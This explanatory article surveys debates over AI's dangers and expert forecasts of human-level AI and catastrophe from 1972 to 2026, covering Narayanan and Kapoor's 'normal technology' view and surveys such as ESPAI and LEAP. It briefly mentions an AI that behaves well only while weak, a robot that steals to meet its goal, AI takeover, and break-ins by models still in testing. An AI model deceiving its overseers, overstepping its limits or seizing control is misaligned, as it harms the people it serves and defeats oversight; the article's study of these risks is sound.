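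John McCarthy called Joseph Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review titled *An Unreasonable Book*. He thought it would be moral to use programs as psychotherapists if they cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce such programs. Weizenbaum thought a patient was owed a human being, whatever the results. Donald Michie wrote that scientists who believed, as he did, that reason and knowledge were on balance forces for good would "react against Weizenbaum's demagogy". This defense of science in general doesn't settle whether a machine should be a therapist or a judge.

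Powell thinks Michie and Weizenbaum had more in common than this exchange suggests. Michie had chosen Weizenbaum's 1972 paper as reading for the Serbelloni conference, and both men worried about programs that nobody could understand. Powell also compares the Serbelloni group, with its interest in human-level machines, to researchers today who study AGI and neglect harms that may come sooner. But the group put off acting on government surveillance, which does not require a superintelligence. Its members may simply have disliked limits on their research.

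### The thinking machine as a myth

Some historians treat the thinking machine as a cultural myth. *Imagining the thinking machine* draws on about 1,800 articles that *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* published up to 1975, of which Natale and Ballatore read about 100 from each magazine closely. Writers often described computers in terms borrowed from biology. In 1950 W. Grey Walter suggested that engineers had copied their own brains without realizing it. Writers also tended to present whatever a machine could not do as something it would do soon. Natale and Ballatore found leading researchers promoting the same ideas, whereas C. Dianne Martin had earlier blamed journalists for such exaggeration and credited computer scientists with resisting it.

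They use "myth" without implying falsehood, quoting the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who wrote that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead", and they try to explain accurate and inaccurate beliefs in the same way. Their study can help explain how the idea spread, but it does not show whether it was wrong. They also argue that controversy helped keep the idea alive, which means the skeptics added to the prominence they objected to. Their choice of magazines may exaggerate that prominence, because they left out *Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computing professionals, after finding too little in it on the subject.

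Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI as Social Technology*. They accuse recent writers on AGI of treating it less as a technology than as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

### Whether it draws attention from present harms

Researchers complained that talk of superintelligence was a distraction before the open letters of 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo did so in *Nature* in 2016. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that AGI was easy to talk about because Bostrom's and Tegmark's books had "wonderful stories" about it, but that this did not make it the greatest risk.

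The pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, promptly published a statement against the letter. They wrote that the letter's hypothetical dangers were the focus of an ideology that "ignores the actual harms" of AI already in use. The harms they listed included the exploitation of workers, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose synthetic content and document their training data. That June, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

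In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

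Reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the February study, it slightly raised their view of AI's capacity to cause such harms. In the May study, it lowered their rating of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and there was no such drop in the larger June study. All the groups in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

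These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But a respondent can rate every danger highly, whereas a legislative committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend the same morning on biased hiring software, and a foundation cannot give the same dollar to two projects. An experiment on individuals who read a few headlines can't show how legislators divide their time or funders their money. To find that out, someone would have to count hearings and grants before and after 2023 and estimate what would have happened without the letters. Concern about extinction might also have increased the total time and money spent on AI's dangers, for example by persuading a government to hire AI specialists who then work on bias as well.

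*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* nevertheless cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Talk of extinction could also be a poor way to get people to act, even if it distracts nobody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when a message dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The paper argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. Ten months after it came out, Jacob Coxon's resignation drew an enormous audience, but that alone does not show sustained pressure.

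### Whether the companies gain from it

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of the end of humanity serves technology companies by making their products sound powerful and by shifting attention from what the companies have done to what future machines might do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy countries' concern with extinction brings more investment into the digital economy, while poorer countries bear the costs.

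Companies may gain from warning about superintelligence, but that doesn't show that the warnings are false. Turing and Wiener gave theirs before there was an AI industry. The companies' interests are also mixed, because a government that believes the warnings may stop them from releasing their products. The charge of self-interest is most convincing when a company asks for rules that it can easily afford and its smaller rivals cannot, and least convincing when the rules would delay its own best model.

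### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that AI will change the economy profoundly, but over decades and under human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative.

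Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention from adoption. After researchers invent a method, such as the language model, someone has to build products with it, people have to change their habits to use them, and firms and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better model does not remove the later ones. American factories were slow to gain from electricity because their owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric one. They benefited only after they had rearranged the factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

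They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn from crashes.

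Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

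Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They argue that if a robot told to get paperclips from a store as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. Bostrom feared a machine that behaves well only while it is weak, and its owners would not catch it this way. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

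They therefore favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm, and reject nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful models. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defenses in email filters and web browsers. They argue that licenses and bans on downloadable models would concentrate the market in a few companies, and that one leak could defeat these restrictions. Most of their proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting accidents, would be useful even if they are wrong about superintelligence. But they also favor open models and more competition, and admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so Gebru and her co-authors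 could accept the argument without giving up any of their own demands.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the results will make these limits irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits are external to AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. One such limit is the time that clinical trials take, which Amodei also allowed for.

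### What changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but not their view of the dangers. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had never relied on slow adoption to argue that misuse was manageable, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to adapt. They also softened their position on restrictions. In 2025 they had opposed nonproliferation policies, including export controls on hardware, but now they called American controls on chips "a modest intervention" and allowed that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They thought such limits would gain a few months at most, and wanted governments to use the time to protect schools, hospitals and power grids.

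In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a conference in Seoul that July, Narayanan (2026) argued for keeping the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through machines that improve themselves. He thought companies could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory but denied that superintelligence or mass unemployment would automatically follow. He agreed that AGI had arrived in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy once people had spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using them. He said one obstacle was the reliability of AI agents, which had improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy had risen sharply.

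In August he and Kapoor described a test of self-improvement in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The underlying paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reports that agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central research questions of two unpublished papers. Those papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the best models have improved since.

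Narayanan also told his audience in Seoul that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Four months later Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which makes that view much harder to maintain, although Narayanan had said that AI does best at tasks where someone can verify the answer. The proof does not affect his claim about adoption. Figures on how quickly hospitals, courts and factories come to depend on AI would test that claim better.

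The break-ins of summer 2026 are a more serious problem for the framework, because the models responsible were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They can fairly reply that containment and monitoring, which they recommend, are the right response. But slow adoption could not have prevented the harm, which came before any customer had adopted the models.

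## What experts answered in surveys, 1972 to 2026

Donald Michie's 1972 questionnaire is the earliest known survey of whether computer scientists expected or feared human-level machines. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", and how great the risk of a takeover was. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear from Michie's published account whether he ran the poll himself, but the archives that Powell used show that he did.

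About 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that. The exact shares are uncertain because Müller and Bostrom list the points on Michie's graph as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%, which add up to only 62%. These figures are probably numbers of people, which would make the shares 29%, 31% and 40%. Respondents could choose only 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years, so someone who expected to wait thirty years had to choose between 20 and 50. Either way, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

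Hardly anyone in the poll chose ten years or less. Two years earlier, *Life* had attributed a forecast of three to eight years to Marvin Minsky and one of fifteen years to his colleagues. The poll suggests that even the fifteen-year forecast was much earlier than most people in the field expected.

About half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered, and respondents may have meant different probabilities by "substantial". Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enrich human intellectual and cultural life, so some of those who saw a substantial risk of takeover probably still expected the research to do good.

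### From 2005 to 2012

After 1972, the next entry in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* is from 2005, when 26 technologists gave a median date of 2085 for human-level AI. AI Impacts reports that they rated its benefit to humanity at 5.6 out of 10. Because of the 33-year gap, nobody can measure how far expectations fell during the AI winters or how quickly they recovered.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The audience included a group of graduate students with military funding and every living participant in the original workshop. The organizers polled the audience and later gave the unpublished results to Müller and Bostrom. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said never and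 41% said more than fifty years. Fewer than one in five expected it within fifty years, compared with about 60% in Michie's poll.

Some of that difference comes from the wording. "Every other aspect" could include emotions or consciousness, which Michie's question did not mention. On the same day, 110 people at the conference estimated when we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Only 14% chose "never", and 46% expected it within fifty years. Some drop in "never" answers makes sense, because understanding the brain should come before simulating it, but a drop of 27 points is hard to explain without the change in wording.

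Several smaller polls followed. In 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked in AGI research, polled 888 readers of his blog, and the median answer fell between 2030 and 2050. At a 2009 AGI conference, 21 people filled in a non-anonymous paper survey. They gave even odds of a machine passing a third-grade exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a typed conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. At a 2011 conference in Oxford, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level machines. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* adds interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012, whose median answer was 2035.

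These dates are close together, but the polls surveyed small or self-selected groups, often of people already interested in AGI. AI Impacts suggests that the agreement is mostly evidence that "people talk to each other and hear about similar famous predictions".

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 was the first to compare groups with different views of the field. It covered four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Members of the first group, whose conference had featured Hubert Dreyfus as a keynote speaker, were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. The survey asked all four groups about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) under its earlier,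 less demanding definition, which covers most professions.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
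| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The groups' dates for HLMI differ by only ten years, but the AGI group gave an existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most cited authors did. The philosophy group expected HLMI almost as late as the most cited authors, but gave a catastrophe more than twice the probability they did.

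People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, so their views had a large influence on the overall figures. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so somewhat fewer than 170 people replied. Across all replies, the mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%, and that of a good or extremely good one was 52%.

The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years. The questionnaire described superintelligence as greatly surpassing every human "in most professions", which is less demanding than Bostrom's usual "practically every field".

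Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several choices. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks with 40% and large datasets with 36%. A third chose "completely unknown" methods. Deep learning was just beginning to dominate the field, and even people interested in human-level AI did not agree that it would lead there.

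Another 18%, or about thirty people, said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year in which HLMI would have an even chance of existing, so most of the thirty seem to have given a date despite their other answer. They may have meant that no single method would be enough, or they may not have thought about the question for long.

### ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023

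Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, whether or not they were interested in AGI. In 2016, 352 researchers answered, about a fifth of those invited. In 2022, 738 answered. For the 2023 round, the team added four more venues and received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the researchers they reached. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave most questions to only a random subset of respondents.

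Under ESPAI's stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two open letters of 2023 all came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the forecast moved thirteen years earlier.

The same people's forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires moved earlier by an average of only one year, and that 11 of them moved later. One reason may be that researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left little room for the dates to move. They may also have concluded that fewer obstacles lay beyond those tasks than they had thought.

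Experts surveyed in 2023 considered mathematical tasks the hardest for AI. They expected it to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the best journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude three years later. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more of them chose one in computing or mathematics (91) than in health care (56) or the arts and media (39). They may have been right about their own jobs, but people also tend to know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's.

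ESPAI asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability at fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Forecasts are consistently later when respondents start from the years. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent given a 50% probability put HLMI 40 years away, while the median respondent asked about 40 years gave a probability of only 30%.

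In 2023 the two versions produced even chances in 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057. This difference of 17 years, from wording alone, is larger than the celebrated thirteen-year shift since 2022. The shift was still real, because even the later of the two dates was closer than the combined forecast had been a year before. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. (The much larger gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is a separate problem.)

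Respondents disagreed more than they realized. In 2016 more than half thought their own forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was "not much" different from the typical researcher's, but those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years and those in North America in 74. By 2023 the share who answered "not much" had fallen to 44%, and respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI only 11 years sooner than everyone else.

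The 2016 respondents were less confident about a rapid intelligence explosion than some people who feared one. Assuming that HLMI existed, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 50% chance within thirty. Respondents thought a dramatic speedup in technological progress generally, for example tenfold, was more likely, giving it a median 80% chance within thirty years.

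### What ESPAI's respondents said about danger

In 2016 ESPAI used nearly the same five outcomes as Müller and Bostrom, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% chance, and the median was 5% again in 2022. The 18% in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey is a mean, so it can't be compared directly with these medians. The mean among the most cited authors in that survey was only 8%.

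In 2023 Grace's team also asked more directly how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The organizers of a public event on the subject at Harvard put a similar question to their audience beforehand, and the mean was 50.5%. The difference shows how much the answer depends on who is asked, but it is little evidence about experts, because the audience had chosen to come and more than two years had passed.

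In 2022, the median answer was 10% for a version of the question that named people's inability to control AI as the cause. Extinction or disempowerment from this cause should not be more likely than from AI advances of every kind, since those include it. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

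In the 2023 survey, about 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these people gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

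Respondents also worried about harms other than extinction. More than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. These are largely the harms that critics said the pause letter neglected. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. In 2016, nearly half of those surveyed already wanted more of this research, and 11% thought there was too much.

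Researchers could support that work and still think the public was worrying for the wrong reasons. In 2016, 74 of them described misunderstandings they thought lay behind people's concerns. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, while only two said people overestimated how far away advanced AI was. Eleven mentioned the belief that AI would control people or come into conflict with them.

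A fourth round of ESPAI took place in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were still to come, and AI Impacts had listed none on its blog by January 2026. ESPAI's most widely quoted figures therefore describe what researchers thought in 2023.

### How ESPAI turns answers into a forecast

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first turn each person's three points into a curve that shows the probability of HLMI by every future year. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today, rise toward 100% and can have a long tail, so that a person who gives a date of 50 years can also leave some probability for 200. With only two adjustable numbers, a gamma curve usually cannot pass exactly through all three points, and the method takes the best available fit. Then, for each year, they average everyone's probabilities. If F₁(t) is the first person's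 probability that HLMI exists within *t* years, the combined forecast for *n* people is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose three respondents, Ann, Ben and Cleo, give the answers below. Their answers almost exactly fit gamma curves of the form 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), where θ is 6 for Ann, 30 for Ben and 60 for Cleo. The last column gives the value of each curve at t = 39 years.

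| Respondent | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 10 | 23 | 99% |
| Ben | 16 | 50 | 117 | 37% |
| Cleo | 32 | 100 | 233 | 14% |
| Average of the curves | 6 | 39 | | 50% |

The combined forecast, which averages the three curves, reaches 50% after 39 years, a date nobody gave. The median of the three even-odds dates is Ben's 50 years, and their mean is about 53. The combined forecast is earlier than both because Ann is almost certain that HLMI will exist within 39 years, and Ben and Cleo each give it a fair chance.

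Ann has even more influence over the early dates. The combined forecast reaches 10% after about six years, when Ann's is at 28%, Ben's at 2% and Cleo's below 1%. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could likewise come from a minority who thought it quite likely and a majority who thought it almost impossible, so it should not be read as the typical researcher's view.

Unlike the median date, the averaged curve reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between them. If Ann, Ben and Cleo had all answered 50 years but with different degrees of confidence, the median would not show the difference. But the averaged curve depends on the gamma curve for years that nobody was asked about. If someone gives a 3% chance within 50 years, that answer gives little information about when they think the chance will reach 50%, so the estimate of that date depends mostly on the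 curve's assumed shape.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

ESPAI's respondents answered on their own, and few of them had a record in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute asked more of participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts individually and then in teams, explained their reasoning, and competed for rewards for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

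The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The two groups remained far apart even after months of argument. Individual estimates of extinction varied even more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero.

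The organizers had hoped that argument would bring the participants closer to agreement or at least reveal what they disagreed about, but it did neither very well. The participants had time to read each other's reasons and had something to gain from changing one another's minds, so the result makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation for the disagreement in other surveys.

### LEAP since 2025

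The same institute also runs LEAP, a panel it surveys monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys, which are meant to find out what computer scientists, economists and other specialists believe and why. About 60 superforecasters also take part.

In the first wave, panelists rated the effect they expected AI to have on society by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans.

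The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. On average, experts now gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Levels 9 and 10 together come close to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI, so the average forecast for something like it by 2040 was roughly one in three.

Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and ended up close to the experts'. Across the panel, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

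In the same wave, the superforecasters' conditional date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel also predicted progress on a METR benchmark that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted a task length of 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. While the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours.

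Experts disagreed widely even on a well-defined question. Sarma and colleagues report that, in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

### LEAP's estimates of catastrophe

In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about global catastrophes directly caused by AI. It defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Panelists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

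In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the medians were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow scenario and two thirds in the rapid one.

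Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before that happened. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

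The experts also saw political dangers. If progress was rapid, they gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 specialists, the main concerns included disruption of the labor market, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

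Wave 10 ran from June 16 to July 7 and asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 under rapid progress, ten years more than under slow progress. The same experts thought that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill about 500,000 people in 2050 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. They expected people around the world to be hardly more satisfied with their lives in either case. Experts expected people to live longest under rapid progress but also saw five times the risk of catastrophe, which helps to explain why the same person can want the technology and fear it.

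In September 2026 the institute put its question about AI catastrophe to four leading AI models. Their median estimate was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the experts' estimates. In July the institute had found that the best model forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, which is a reason to take the models' figures seriously, but that test used questions that resolve much sooner than 2050.

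All of these survey waves took place before the disclosures and resignations of the late summer and fall and Alpöge's proof in November, so they do not measure how experts reacted to those events.

### A poll of AI safety leaders

Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, gave much higher estimates of danger. The organizers polled them in February 2026, before the meeting, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

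The safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, and none gave a date later than 2045. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, although LEAP also sets conditions on price and availability and requires most of the panel to agree. The safety leaders expected their milestone 17 years sooner than LEAP's experts expected theirs, even though it included physical work. Several attendees said they would have given earlier dates if the question had left out physical jobs.

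People who think that AI is dangerous and will arrive soon are the most likely to make a career of preventing the danger, so we should expect high figures from this group. The poll still shows what its members believe, and some of their answers were less predictable. When asked where their community should put more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly less work on the risk of AI itself taking over, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more.

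They also disagreed about what they were predicting. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another took disempowerment to mean a future where few or none of our values survive. So the two could give very different probabilities even if they expected the same future.

### The figures side by side

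The dates in the table below refer to different achievements, given in parentheses. ESPAI's dates are the points at which an average curve reaches 50%, while most of the others are medians of people's answers.

The risk figures are even harder to compare. An AI that took control of the world without killing anyone would count as a disaster in the safety leaders' poll but not in LEAP. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity and left the rest in charge would count in LEAP but not in the safety leaders' poll. Some questions set a deadline of 2100, and others had no deadline. Only the ESPAI rows should be read as a trend, because ESPAI used the same definition of HLMI in all three rounds shown.

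| Survey | Who answered | Date for even odds | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | 2022 (adult human intelligence) | About half called takeover "negligible" |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technologists | 2085 (human-level AI) | Benefit rated 5.6 out of 10 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference attendees | After 2056; 41% said never (every aspect of intelligence) | No published figure |
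| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 replies from four groups | 2040 (most professions) | 18% mean for an extremely bad outcome |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 published researchers | 2061 (every task) | 5% median for an extremely bad outcome |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 published researchers | 2060 (every task) | 5% median for an extremely bad outcome |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | Not compared here | Extinction from AI by 2100: 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters (medians) |
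| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | 2047 (every task) | 5% median, 16.2% mean for extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | 2033 (over 90% of roles) | 25% median for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
| LEAP, April to June 2026 | Expert panel | 2050, if the panel ever agrees that AGI exists (non-physical work) | 5% median for AI killing over 10% of people by 2100 |

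## How reliable expert forecasts and surveys have been

A survey of forecasts can mislead in two ways. Respondents may have no firm belief, so that a small change in the question produces a very different answer. Or they may report a firm belief accurately and still be wrong. Researchers can learn a good deal about the first problem from the surveys' own data. They can detect the second only by comparing forecasts with what happened, and until recently few of the forecasts could be checked this way.

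### Two dates for nearly the same event

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation of labor only by 2116, although the two describe nearly the same thing. That gap of 69 years compares with 75 in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022. Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain it.

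They list several possible explanations besides some respondents thinking of adoption. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the other question had to start by giving dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

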